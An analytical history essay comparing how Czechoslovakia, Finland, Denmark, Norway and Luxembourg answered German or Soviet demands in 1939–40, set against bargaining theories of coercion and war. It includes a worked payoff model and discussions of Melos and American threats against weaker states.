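# Small states choosing capitulation or resistance against overwhelming force

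## The five decisions, and what counts as capitulation

Between March 1939 and May 1940, five small European states each had to decide how to respond to a far stronger neighbour. Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Norway and Luxembourg faced Germany, and Finland faced the Soviet Union. Germany took Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Luxembourg within hours, almost without fighting. Finland fought for three and a half months and Norway for two. None of the five could have won alone, so weakness by itself cannot explain why two of them fought.

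At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take Czechoslovakia's border districts, where most of the country's fortifications stood. Emil Hácha, an elderly judge, became president of what was left. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact whose secret protocol put Finland in the Soviet sphere of influence. Germany invaded Poland a week later, and Britain and France declared war but did little fighting in the west that winter. In April 1940 Germany invaded Norway for its ports and Denmark for airfields to support the Norwegian invasion. In May it attacked France through the Low Countries, and Luxembourg was on the route.

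| State | Date | Attacker | Demand | Time allowed | Answer | Fighting | Legal position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 15 March 1939 | Germany | Place the Czech lands under German "protection"; no resistance | Part of one night | Hácha signed shortly before 4 a.m. | A skirmish at one barracks | German protectorate with Hácha as president; Slovakia a separate client state |
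| Finland | 30 November 1939 | Soviet Union | Border land, islands and a naval base, in exchange for land elsewhere | About a month of talks, no final deadline | Refusal of the main demands | 105 days | Independent, after ceding about a tenth of its territory |
| Denmark | 9 April 1940 | Germany | Accept occupation as "protection"; no resistance | An immediate answer; the cabinet took under two hours | Ceasefire under protest | A few hours | Sovereign on paper, with its own government until August 1943 |
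| Norway | 9 April 1940 | Germany | The same as in Denmark | An immediate answer; the cabinet took about an hour | Refusal | 62 days | Government in exile in London, German rule at home |
| Luxembourg | 10 May 1940 | Germany | Keep the population from hindering German troops | None: the note came after the troops | A protest from an official; the ministers had gone | A few hours | Government in exile; annexation in fact |

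### Threats, force and promises

A strong state can use brute force to take what it wants from a weak one without needing its consent. Three German armoured divisions crossed into Luxembourg at 4.35 a.m. on 10 May 1940, before any German diplomat had asked the Luxembourg government to let them through. A strong state can instead use coercion, which means getting another state to act by threatening harm that it can avoid by complying. Germany coerced Hácha in Berlin by threatening to destroy Prague with bombers unless he signed.

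Compellence is coercion that demands a change, such as the Soviet claim on Finnish land in the autumn of 1939. Deterrence demands only that the other side refrain from something. Luxembourg faced this in August 1939, when the German minister there promised that Germany would respect the country's territory as long as it stayed neutral, which was also a warning about what would follow if it did not.

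Compellence is the harder of the two. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (Pauly and Weiss, 2025) puts its historical success rate at only 35 per cent. Of the five states, two complied with a demand (Czechoslovakia and Denmark), two refused (Finland and Norway), and Luxembourg gave no answer that counts as either. Two out of four is not far from that rate, but four famous cases from one war can't confirm or refute it.

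An attacker can threaten denial, which means making defence fail, or punishment, which means inflicting pain, above all on civilians. Danish ministers faced both threats on the same morning. According to the National Museum of Denmark's *German occupation (1940-1945)*, they judged German military superiority too great to justify further resistance (denial) and feared heavy bombing of Danish towns (punishment).

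Pauly and Weiss argue that threats have to be conditional as well as believable, because a state that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to comply. In their view, a coercer therefore has to balance punishment with assurance, the promise that a state which complies will be spared further harm and further demands. The memorandum that Germany delivered in Luxembourg on 10 May gave a textbook assurance that Germany had no intention of violating the country's territorial integrity and political independence "either now or in future". It also guaranteed Luxembourg's overseas possessions. Luxembourg had none, and someone in Berlin had probably copied the clause from the notes for Belgium and the Netherlands.

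### Three questions

Capitulation is a government's decision to stop or forgo armed defence and accept the stronger power's control. Resistance is armed defence that the lawful government orders or upholds. Later action against an occupier, such as leaflets, strikes or sabotage, counts as underground activity and does not turn an earlier capitulation into resistance.

The phrase "accept control" in the definition is vague. It is easier to check when split into three narrower questions: whether the state's forces fought, whether its government gave up its legal claim to rule the country, and whether its administration worked for the occupier.

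| State | Did the forces fight? | Did the government give up its claim? | Did the administration work for the occupier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | No, apart from one barracks | Yes, by Hácha's signature | Yes |
| Finland | Yes | No | No |
| Denmark | Briefly | No | Yes, under its own ministers until August 1943 |
| Norway | Yes | No | Yes, in the occupied areas |
| Luxembourg | Barely | No | Yes, until the Germans dismissed its leaders |

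Some of these answers need explaining. Finland yielded to demands in the sense that it gave up land in the treaty that ended its war, but the Finnish government went on governing the rest and no Soviet official directed its ministries. For Czechoslovakia, the answer about the legal claim depends on who counts as the government. Hácha signed the claim away in March 1939. His predecessor, Edvard Beneš, later led a government in exile (a lawful government that continues its claim and its war from abroad) and treated the signature as void. But Hácha was the president in office at the time, and the decision to yield was his.

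Denmark protested, kept its king and cabinet, and legally remained a sovereign state, but it did not press its claim to sovereignty against the occupier. In June 1941, the Allied governments met at St James's Palace in London and resolved to keep fighting until victory. Norway, Luxembourg and a provisional Czechoslovak government signed the resolution. No Danish government did, because the only one was in Copenhagen under German occupation.

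The question about the administration is the weakest test of the three. Norway's Supreme Court set up a council to run civil affairs in the occupied districts six days after the invasion, while Norwegian troops were still fighting, and nobody calls Norway's decision of 9 April a capitulation because of it. Services such as the waterworks have to keep running, and the law of war expects civil servants to stay at their posts. Their work is evidence of the government's decision only when the lawful government directs it on the occupier's terms, as in Copenhagen and Prague.

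### Luxembourg, 10 May 1940

The definition is hardest to apply to Luxembourg, a country of about 290,000 inhabitants. When the great powers guaranteed its independence in London in 1867, they bound it to permanent neutrality, made it dismantle its fortress and allowed it only enough troops to keep order. In May 1940 it had 425 soldiers and 246 gendarmes to face about 50,000 Germans with 600 tanks.

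Months earlier, on 4 January 1940, Grand Duchess Charlotte and the cabinet had decided that she and the government would try to go abroad if the Germans came. When Germany occupied the country in 1914, her sister Marie-Adélaïde, then Grand Duchess, had stayed, which brought the monarchy into disrepute. Charlotte did not mean to repeat that. She and the cabinet moved part of the gold reserve to Belgium, put money aside in the legations in Brussels and Paris, and left a sealed envelope in Paris with a formal request for French military help.

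The exiled ministers gave their reasons for leaving in the Government of Luxembourg's *Luxembourg and the German Invasion, Before and After*, published in London in 1942. They wanted to fight for the country's independence and avoid any appearance of collaboration, and they thought rescue could only come from outside. They admitted that many people at home disapproved of the departure at first. The book is a wartime plea to Allied readers and some of its figures are unreliable, but the gold and the envelope suggest that the plan existed before the invasion.

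The government built the Schuster Line, which consisted of 41 sets of concrete blocks and iron gates, 36 on the German border and five on the French. Nine radio posts along the German border were to report the progress of an invasion. Nobody thought the barriers would stop an army, but about a month before the invasion the German minister, von Radowitz, protested against them to Foreign Minister Joseph Bech. Bech replied that he would feel much easier if von Radowitz could say he was personally convinced that Germany did not intend to violate Luxembourg's neutrality. According to the Government of Luxembourg, von Radowitz did not answer.

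On 9 May the government obtained a German staff order, dated 23 April, that sent small parties of armed men in civilian clothes to bridges and crossroads around Ettelbruck and Diekirch ahead of the main force. The first reports of shooting reached the authorities at about 2 a.m. the next morning. They closed the border gates at 3.15, and German tanks crossed the barriers at 4.35 on wooden ramps brought for the purpose. Most of Luxembourg's soldiers stayed in their barracks. The men at the border were gendarmes and soldiers who had volunteered for guard duty. At the Wormeldange bridge, two customs officers ordered the Germans to halt but did not fire. German troops held the capital before noon. Luxembourg had seven men wounded and 76 captured. According to the ministers' book, some men were also killed, but a state commemoration in 1948 counted no dead.

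The ministers left the capital by car at 6.30, taking side roads to avoid the German machine-gun posts. When von Radowitz arrived at the government offices with his memorandum at 7, he found only Albert Wehrer, the secretary-general. Wehrer accepted the paper, said that he could not answer for an absent government, and protested against the invasion. Charlotte crossed into France at about 7.45. French cavalry came to help, crossing the southern border at 8 a.m., but lost five men and withdrew behind the Maginot Line.

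#### The officials who stayed

Wehrer and four other senior officials then ran the country. Sources describe their role differently. According to the Government of Luxembourg, their commission handled routine business, never had any legislative power, and was the kind of temporary body that international law provides for. Europe Remembers' *Luxembourg* says the commission took over the government's tasks and was in constant contact with the German forces. Tageblatt's column *Historikersträit* (roughly, "historians' quarrel") is about whether the commission amounted to a de facto government in place of the exiled one, and some of the historians it cites have used that term. On 16 May Wehrer asked the 32 deputies present in the Chamber to appoint a "government commission". According to one account in the column, he had already agreed the project with von Radowitz and the German military commanders.

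That goes beyond routine business, and the exiled ministers had good reason to play it down. If Wehrer's commission was Luxembourg's government, then Luxembourg did capitulate, much as Denmark did, though about a week late. But the lawful government still existed in France and was asking for Allied help. It had told its officials to keep the civil administration running, which hardly authorized them to form a new government in agreement with the occupier. The commission looks more like officials exceeding their mandate than a state accepting foreign control.

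The conduct of those officials was still in question long after the war. A record of the Chambre des Députés, Luxembourg's parliament, describes the historian Vincent Artuso presenting a report meant to help the government decide whether it owed the Jewish community an apology for the Luxembourg authorities' conduct under the occupation. Leaving the country did not put the ministers beyond scrutiny either, since Artuso had argued in December 2013 that he had to examine the government in exile as well as the commission.

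#### Annexation, census and strike

Germany soon stopped needing the commission. On 21 July 1940, ten weeks after the promise to respect the country's independence, Gustav Simon, the Nazi party chief of the neighbouring German district, became head of a civil administration. The Luxembourg City Tourist Office's *Former seat of the Nazi civil administration of Luxembourg (1940-1944)* says his task was to "completely 'germanise Luxembourg'". He banned French, declared the constitution abolished, shut down parliament and by early 1941 had dismissed the commission. The Germans imprisoned Wehrer. In February 1941 the occupiers announced that Luxembourg belonged to a German district, though they had passed no formal act of annexation. This is usually called a "de facto" annexation, as in the subtitle of *The German Administration in Luxemburg 1940–1942* (Fletcher, 1970).

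After taking the land by force, Simon used coercion to make the inhabitants say that they were German. According to the Government of Luxembourg, nobody could take a job, hire a worker or buy raw materials without a permit from the labour office. The office dealt only with members of the German labour organisation, which accepted only members of the Volksdeutsche Bewegung, the movement for union with Germany. People without work went to Germany to break stones on the roads.

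On 10 October 1941 the Germans held a census that asked about nationality, mother tongue and ethnic belonging, and ruled out "Luxembourgish" as an answer. The underground had first urged people not to fill in the form, but then told them to answer "Luxembourgish" to all three questions. The Germans cancelled the count. The exiled ministers claimed that 96 per cent of people in the towns and 99 per cent in the country had given that answer, but did not explain how they knew. Using the surviving forms, the historians Blasen and Scuto (2024) found 62 per cent in the district of Esch and 50 per cent in the town of Dudelange. They examined only one district, so the national figure remains unknown, but it was surely far below 99 per cent. Blasen and Scuto point out that the government still spoke of more than 90 per cent in 2019. In its October 2024 statement, reproduced in Chronicle.lu's *National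 Remembrance Day 2024* (2024), it referred only to "many people".

Even a bare majority showed considerable defiance in a place where people could lose their livelihoods for the wrong allegiance. Simon had wanted the census answers for a card index of the population by ethnicity. Blasen and Scuto (2024) report in *Von der Personenstandsaufnahme zur Erhebung des Volkstums* that on 13 October, a day after it became plain that the census had failed, the Nazi newspaper printed his decree ordering officials to compile the index anyway.

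At the end of August 1942, Germany began conscripting young Luxembourgers into its army. In response, a strike started in Wiltz and spread across the country, and the Germans executed 21 people. The strike and the earlier response to the census were both underground resistance. They show what the population did more than a year after the government had made its choice, so they should not count for or against that choice.

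#### Had Luxembourg capitulated?

A reasonable argument can be made that Luxembourg capitulated. The German army wanted a clear road to France on 10 May and got one. Most of Luxembourg's soldiers were in barracks and its civil servants were at their desks, as ministers had instructed, so a German officer driving through would have seen little difference from Denmark.

But capitulation requires accepting the stronger power's control, and the government refused that whenever it had a say. It appealed to France and Britain on the day of the invasion. It recruited for a Luxembourg legion in France, which had more than 2,000 volunteers by mid-June, according to the Government of Luxembourg, before the French armistice ended the scheme. It was silent for part of that summer because Spain and Portugal, where the ministers had taken refuge, allowed no political activity, but it sent a formal note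 of protest through its legation in Washington at the beginning of September. According to the short history *1940-1945*, this stance earned Luxembourg full international recognition immediately after the war. So Luxembourg did not capitulate, but it did not really resist either. It was unable to fight, and a few gendarmes exchanging shots at the border fall well short of an armed defence.

### A signature, a ceasefire and a departure

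People say of Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Luxembourg alike that they "submitted within hours". The phrase covers three different acts, which gave Germany different things.

Hácha, the lawful head of state, signed a document placing his country in German hands. Hitler could show it to anyone who called the occupation a conquest. He also got the Czech army's weapons undamaged. Once Hácha had signed, he had nothing left to bargain with.

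The Danish government ordered a ceasefire under protest. Germany gained a quiet country with a working government, but the arrangement depended on that government's continued cooperation, which left the Danes some bargaining power. According to the National Museum of Denmark, in August 1943 the Germans demanded the death penalty for sabotage, the ministers refused, and the government ceased to function on 29 August. By then it had governed under occupation for more than three years.

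Luxembourg's ministers left, and no one with authority to consent remained. Simon spent almost two years trying to manufacture that consent with petitions, labour permits and the census. In May 1942 he gave up the pretence and told workers at Rodange that there would never be a plebiscite, because the matter had been decided when German soldiers crossed the frontier. By his own account, then, Germany took Luxembourg by brute force, so it should not be counted as a success of coercion, however quickly it fell. Czechoslovakia and Denmark are the cases in which a government heard a German threat and did what Germany asked.

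## When yielding looks better than fighting

Whether it was reasonable for Hácha and the Danish ministers to comply depends on what each government could expect to keep by yielding and what it could expect to keep by fighting. Two short sums set out the comparison:

Fighting is worth pV + (1 − p)dV − C + R

Yielding is worth qsV + (1 − q)bV

A state that fights either keeps its independence or gets whatever the victor leaves it, and it suffers the losses of war in both cases. A state that yields gets the share the attacker promised, or a different and usually smaller one if the attacker breaks its word.

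| Letter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of independence | 100 |
| p | Chance that fighting preserves independence | 0.05 |
| d | Share of V left after defeat | 0.1 |
| C | Cost of fighting | 30 |
| R | Value of having fought | 10 |
| s | Share of V promised to a state that yields | 0.5 |
| q | Chance that the attacker keeps the promise | 0.8 |
| b | Share of V left if the attacker breaks it | 0.1 |

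The chance p includes both victory on the battlefield and cases where a beaten army can still save its country because the attacker settles for less than it came for or military aid from third countries arrives in time. R is what a country gains from fighting even if it loses, such as self-respect or a claim on its allies. R also includes avoiding the reputational loss a state expects because yielding once invites later demands.

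### A worked example

The values in the table are only illustrative, since nobody can measure independence in points. With these values, fighting is worth 5 + 9.5 − 30 + 10 = −5.5 and yielding is worth 40 + 2 = 42, so yielding is much better. The next table shows the results when only p and q change.

| Chance that fighting works (p) | Chance of a kept promise (q) | Fighting | Yielding | Better choice |
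|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | −5.5 | 42 | Yield |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | −5.5 | 14 | Yield |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 17 | 42 | Yield |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 17 | 14 | Fight |

Distrust of the attacker is not enough reason to fight in this example. Even a government certain of betrayal expects 10 from yielding and −5.5 from fighting a nearly hopeless war, because a betrayed state ends up with as much as a defeated one but avoids the war. Some hope of winning is not enough either if the attacker is 80 per cent likely to keep its word, since fighting is then better only when p is above 0.58. In general, fighting is better when p is greater than (4q + 2)/9, a threshold that rises from 0.22 when the promise is worthless to 0.67 when it is certain.

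A government can also choose a hopeless fight because it values resistance itself. With p at 0.05 and q at 0.1, fighting becomes the better choice once R rises from 10 to about 30, the whole cost of the war. Leaders who say that honour requires resistance are in effect claiming that R is that large.

The comparison treats a government as one person making one final decision, but a government can fight for a few weeks and then settle, which may gain it most of R for a fraction of C. The comparison also assumes that d and b are equal, although an attacker angered by resistance might leave a defeated country with less than it would leave a betrayed one.

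### Fearon's puzzle

If both sides can do these sums, it is hard to see why they would ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the problem with two people dividing $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to "go to war" for an even chance at the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. They should agree on one of those splits and save the $40 they would have spent on fighting.

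In the general version, two states dispute something worth 1, and the stronger would win a war over it with probability w. (Fearon calls this p, but p already has another meaning here.) War costs the stronger state c₁ and the weaker state c₂. The stronger expects w − c₁ from war, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. The weaker expects 1 − w − c₂, so it prefers any settlement that gives the stronger less than w + c₂. Any settlement between those two limits is better than war for both, and because war always costs something, such a settlement always exists.

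If the stronger state's chance of winning, w, is 0.95 and war would cost the weaker state 0.3, the upper limit on what the weaker state would concede to avoid war is 1.25, which is more than the whole prize. The stronger state can therefore demand everything, and the weaker one should hand it over. Fearon's result assumes that leaders dislike gambling with their country's survival, and he allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

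One of Fearon's three reasons why the bargain can still fail is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. A small state knows better than its enemy how hard it will fight, but saying so isn't convincing, because a state that meant to give in would say the same thing. Fearon shows that when the defender can make any claim without consequence, the attacker makes the same demand whatever the defender says. Steps that a bluffing state would be less willing to take, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing, but they can themselves raise the risk of war.

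Military strength can be just as hard to reveal. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had reason to think so, since its intelligence service was far better and it knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed a boast, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, the plan would have been less likely to work.

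A bargain can also fail because neither side can commit to keeping it. No court enforces treaties between states, and some concessions make the next demand easier to press. Fearon's main example is land with military value. A state that gives up a fortified border is weaker when its neighbour demands more. He adds that this leads to war only under restrictive conditions, since even the smallest practical transfer of land would have to change the military odds sharply.

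In the worked example, a state must deeply distrust the attacker to justify refusing a small demand. If the attacker wants a tenth of the country, s is 0.9, and even a state with a 0.3 chance of preserving its independence should fight only if it thinks the attacker is less than about 9 per cent likely to stop there. A state has some grounds for an estimate that low if its neighbour asks for the fortifications in particular.

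Fearon's third reason is that some prizes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. He finds this reason less convincing than the other two because states can usually offer money or make concessions on another issue. When they can't, he thinks the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the prize itself.

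In the terms of the comparison, private information keeps the attacker from knowing p, C and R, a commitment problem lowers q, and an indivisible prize rules out the middle values of s. Another obstacle appears in *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, which describes a laboratory game in which one player can pay another to avoid a costly conflict. Binding offers reduced the number of conflicts, as theory predicts, but 30 per cent of the responders rejected binding offers, even though these were certain to be kept. The stakes were far smaller than the fate of a country, but the result suggests that some people will accept a loss to refuse terms they dislike.

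### Melos

The oldest famous case is in the *History of the Peloponnesian War* by the Athenian historian Thucydides. In 416 BC Athens, then in a long struggle with Sparta, sent about 3,000 soldiers to the small island of Melos, a Spartan colony that wanted to stay neutral. Before attacking, the Athenians sent envoys to talk to the island's leaders. Thucydides was in exile at the time and composed the dialogue himself, so it shows how he thought such a choice worked and is not a transcript.

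The Athenians offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute. They refused to discuss justice, which they said mattered only between equals. The Melians proposed to remain neutral and friendly to both sides, but the Athenians said their other subjects would see this as weakness. The Melians refused to submit, saying they trusted in the gods and in help from Sparta. Athens besieged the city and took it that winter. The Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent their own settlers.

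Private information explains little of the Melians' refusal to yield. Both sides agreed that Athens was far stronger. They disagreed about whether Sparta would come to Melos's aid, but the Melians do not appear to have known anything about Spartan plans that Athens did not. Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, two sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so his theory does not account for the Melians' optimism.

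Zenpundit's *Thucydides Roundtable, Book IV* argues instead that the Melians probably did not find the Athenian threat credible, because their leaders can hardly have thought honour worth the destruction of their people. But this infers their beliefs from the outcome, and people who knowingly take a bad gamble can meet the same outcome. With an army camped on the island, the Melians can't have had much doubt that Athens would attack. They may well have doubted that it would kill every man, in which case they expected d to be well above zero.

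A commitment problem doesn't fit the Melian refusal very well either. In Thucydides' account, the Melians object to subjection itself, not to the risk that Athens would break its word, and say they will not give up in a moment the liberty of a city that has stood for 700 years. Tribute and alliance were a middle position between independence and destruction, so the dispute was not over an indivisible prize, but the Melians thought that position was worth very little. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.15 in the worked example, yielding is worth only 14 even when the attacker is 80 per cent likely to keep its promise. A government that also believes it has a 0.3 chance of rescue will then fight, because fighting is worth 17.

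Fearon's reasons better explain why Athens, the stronger side, refused to leave Melos neutral. He argues that a state may choose a damaging war over a concession that would lead others to think it can't bear the burden of fighting. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a commentary on American "red lines" over chemical weapons, describes Athens as believing that its international standing was at risk over Melos.

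### Fighting to discourage the next demand

A small state or group may also fight a losing war to develop a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Fearon mentions Finland and the Chechens as examples. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this idea to explain why threats against much weaker opponents often fail.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* presents the argument as a game that gets more complicated in stages. To use illustrative numbers again, a coercer demands a share of something worth 1 and has a 0.6 chance of winning a war over it. If the coercer knows exactly how much a war would harm the target, it demands just enough to make the target indifferent between yielding and fighting, and the target accepts without a war.

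Now suppose the coercer doesn't know whether the target is tough or weak. War would cost a tough target 0.1 and a weak one 0.3, so a tough target will give up as much as 0.7 to avoid war, and a weak one as much as 0.9. Asking for 0.7 is safe, while asking for 0.9 gains more if the target is weak but means war if it is tough. If war would cost the coercer 0.1, it should take this gamble whenever it thinks the target is more likely to be weak than tough. If war would cost it only 0.02, it should gamble even when the chance of meeting a tough target is as high as 62 per cent. Greater power can therefore produce more refusals, because a stronger coercer can risk asking for more.

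The last stage adds a possible second demand over a different issue, worth half as much today. A weak target that accepts the first demand reveals its weakness, so the coercer will demand 0.9 next time. If it fights, the coercer thinks it is tough and demands only 0.7. A weak target will therefore refuse any first demand above 0.8, although it would have accepted 0.9 without a second round. At exactly 0.8 the two choices are equal, because accepting leaves 0.2 now and 0.05 later, while fighting is worth 0.1 now and 0.15 later.

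The damage that yielding does to a target's reputation doesn't have to cause a war. A coercer that understands the target's position can lower its first demand to 0.8 or offer something in return, and a weak target will then accept. But *Goliath's Curse* argues that strong coercers are more likely to underestimate this damage and so offer too little to make up for it. Sechser's example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Soviet negotiators spent much of the talks trying to find out how much the Finns would concede, and at one point repeatedly pointed to islands on a map and asked whether Finland would give them up.

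This argument works much better for a demand for some land than for a demand for the whole country, because a state that loses everything in the first war has no later demands to discourage. In the model, the target survives the first war and faces a second demand. A weak target also has no reason to bluff if the coercer is so strong that even a tough target would give up everything rather than fight, both now and later. In the example, this is the case if the coercer's chance of winning is 0.95.

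Treisman (2004) argues that fighting may improve a state's reputation for resolve but uses up the resources it needs to fight or deter later opponents. If a state faces several possible enemies, giving way to one can leave it better able to deter the others. This matters less to a country with a single dangerous neighbour, but fighting could still cost that country most of its army before the neighbour returns.

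### How often threats work

To test arguments like these, *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collected 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as who held a piece of territory, and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser recorded whether the target complied fully, partly or not at all, and counted only full compliance as success. The five-year period with the most threats was 1935 to 1939. Czechoslovakia was a target six times between 1918 and 2001, placing it among the ten most frequently threatened states.

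| Type of threat | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 87 of 210 | 41.4% |
| Threatening state had the higher military spending | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatening state had the lower military spending | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear state against a non-nuclear one | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| With troop movements or another show of force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
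| Without one | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

The overall rate is slightly higher than the 35 per cent that Pauly and Weiss give. Surprisingly, states with higher military spending succeeded less often. Sechser's theory predicts this, but the result isn't strong evidence for it. A weak state probably makes a threat only when it has good reason to expect success, and a strong one may ask for more. The table controls for neither, and Sechser says that such simple comparisons can't replace a fuller statistical analysis. "Higher spending" also puts states with slightly larger budgets in the same group as those that could quickly overrun their opponents. The figures therefore don't show how threats work when the difference in strength is overwhelming.

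The result for shows of force fits Fearon's point about cheap talk, since words alone worked only one time in eight. But it doesn't prove that troop movements cause compliance, because states may be more willing to move troops when they care more about the outcome.

*From Melos to Baghdad* (Allen and Fordham 2011) asked more directly why weak states refuse. It tested several explanations with two standard datasets, one of militarised disputes and one of international crises. A weak state might not believe the threat. It might expect that guerrilla war would eventually make the country not worth occupying, which would raise p even if its regular army had no chance. It might especially value sovereignty and territory. Or its political institutions might make it hard for its leaders to deliver the concession, even if they wanted to.

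The evidence supported explanations based on whether the threat was credible and on what the weak state valued. It makes sense that credibility matters, since a government that thinks the other side is bluffing can refuse without expecting a war. But credibility can't explain much once enemy troops are crossing the border, so what states value is more useful for explaining responses to the invasions of 1940.

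### American threats against weak states

Most opponents of the United States since 1945 have been far weaker militarily, yet they have often refused its demands. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* counts 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. It chose coercion in 23 and brute force in the other seven. The weaker states resisted in about half of the coercion cases, and about half of those ended only in war. Threats without force failed in 13 of the 19 cases where the United States tried them first. Even so, it achieved its main aims in 20 of the 30 crises, so refusal often delayed American success without preventing it.

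Haun thinks that weak states resist mainly because the demand threatens the survival of the state or its rulers. He contrasts this with the commitment explanation, in which the state could tolerate the current demand but fears that more would follow. In the comparison above, the survival explanation corresponds to a low s and the commitment explanation to a low q.

His account of Iraq in 1991 shows why a ruler may choose to fight even when yielding might be better for most of his people. After weeks of bombing, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet-brokered plan to withdraw his army from Kuwait over 21 days. President George H. W. Bush rejected it and gave him 48 hours. To meet that deadline, the army would have had to abandon its heavy weapons and prepared defences, which would have left Iraq's southern border exposed and Saddam vulnerable to a revolt. Saddam chose to face a ground war he had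 little chance of winning.

Haun argues that no threat is likely to make a state agree to its own demise while it can still resist. If he is right, states should almost never capitulate as Czechoslovakia did. He acknowledges in a note that Germany coerced Czechoslovakia into giving up homeland territory, as the Soviet Union did with the three Baltic states, and calls such cases rare. They may still fit his rule if those governments no longer had any real means of resisting. But showing this would take evidence beyond the fact that they yielded, because otherwise no capitulation could count against the rule.

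Some failed threats were also never meant to win compliance. Haun points out that a strong state may make demands while it is still moving its army into place, or because it wants a refusal that will justify a war. In 1991 the White House was more worried that Saddam would comply than that he would refuse, because compliance would have left his best troops intact. Sechser includes insincere threats too, because the target often can't recognise them at the time. Both counts may therefore understate how often a threat works when the stronger state wants to avoid a war.

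### What these counts leave out

The German invasions of Denmark and Norway don't fit Sechser's definition well. He counts an attack only if a demand came before it, and he excludes threats between states already fighting each other. On 9 April 1940 Germany delivered its demands while its troops were landing. Both governments could still choose how to respond, but agreeing would not keep the Germans out. Luxembourg fits the definition even less well, because the German note arrived after the tanks.

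Sechser's data can also miss governments that yield early. He excludes implied demands because he wants cases in which both sides understood the threat. This is sensible, but it leaves out small states that give a powerful neighbour what it wants before being asked. The data also omit threats that a strong state decided not to make because it expected a refusal. Counting the early concessions would raise the success rate of threats and counting the abandoned threats would probably lower it, but nobody knows which group is larger.

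The datasets that Allen and Fordham used include many events in which nobody made a coercive demand. Sechser could match only 124 of 1,881 militarised disputes and 117 of 435 crises to threats in his own collection. The disputes include minor incidents such as airspace violations and border guards shooting at each other, so a state that did not back down may not have refused a demand.

Haun's cases are closer to those of 1940 in the difference in strength, but the United States was usually far away and did not want to annex the countries it threatened. A government that gave in to Washington could normally expect its country to survive. Governments facing Germany and the Soviet Union could not, so promises about how they would be treated if they yielded mattered much more. Sechser's data can't show whether such promises are worth trusting, because he records whether the target complied and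 whether the stronger state got its way by force, but not what happened to the states that complied.

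## The threat to destroy Prague: Czechoslovakia, March 1939

Czechoslovakia yielded to Germany twice in six months. In September 1938 President Edvard Beneš gave up the border districts while he still had a large army. Emil Hácha had very little army left when he gave up the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. He had probably abandoned the idea of fighting before he heard Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, threaten to bomb Prague, though that threat is the usual explanation for his decision.

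### What Munich had taken

The districts that Germany took after Munich covered 28,291 square kilometres and had about 2.8 million German and 727,000 Czech inhabitants, according to *Smutné výročí* ("A sad anniversary"; Jalůvka, 1999), an article in a Czech military journal. They contained most of the border fortifications and much of the country's industry. About 66 per cent of the country's coal went to Germany, according to *Nazis take Czechoslovakia* (2009). Hungary then took 11,833 square kilometres in the south and east, and Poland took 805 in the north.

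Munich also ended the French alliance in practice. France had promised since the 1920s to defend Czechoslovakia, but at Munich it helped to divide the country. In return, the four powers offered to guarantee the new borders, but Germany never gave its guarantee. When France asked about it in February 1939, the German foreign ministry replied that Czechoslovakia's relations with Hungary and Poland were still too tense for one.

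Hitler had said in September 1938 that he wanted no Czechs in Germany. On 21 October he ordered his army to be ready to destroy what remained of their state at any time. By giving up their fortifications, the Czechs had made the kind of concession that Fearon warns about, because it left them much less able to refuse the next demand.

By March 1939 the Czechoslovak army had about 117,000 conscripts, including those in Slovakia and in Ruthenia, the eastern tip of the country. Jalůvka writes that every barracks in the Czech lands was within a few hours' march of the border, and that German motorised troops could reach some of them in under an hour. The only practical plan was to pull back to the short, hilly frontier between Moravia and Slovakia and fight there.

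Slovakia's secession left the Czech army with no friendly territory to retreat into and its aircraft with nowhere to go. On 13 March Hitler told Jozef Tiso, whom Prague had just dismissed as head of the Slovak regional government, that he would protect Slovakia if it declared independence at once. According to Radio Prague International's *March 15, 1939* (2019), the alternative was occupation, and Hitler gave Tiso a draft of the declaration. The Slovak parliament voted for independence shortly after noon the next day.

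The secession also gave Britain a reason to do nothing. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain at first told the House of Commons that the state whose borders Britain had promised to guarantee had collapsed from within.

### Beneš in September 1938

Czechoslovakia had far stronger defences under Beneš in September 1938 than it did in March 1939. It mobilised on 23 September and soon had more than a million men under arms, and it still held its fortifications. General Ludvík Krejčí, who commanded the army, wanted to resist.

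Many civilians did too. In May about 300 scientists, artists and other public figures had signed a manifesto promising to defend democracy. Kokoška (2022) reports that Prague's city council endorsed it unanimously and that tens of thousands of people signed it. But the main newspapers did not print it, and some of the country's best-known writers, including Karel Čapek, did not sign it.

Britain and France had told Beneš that he would fight alone if he refused their terms. He thought a war without allies would destroy the nation, and he expected a wider European war in which the Czechs could recover what they had lost. His government accepted the Munich terms on 30 September. He resigned five days later and soon left for London.

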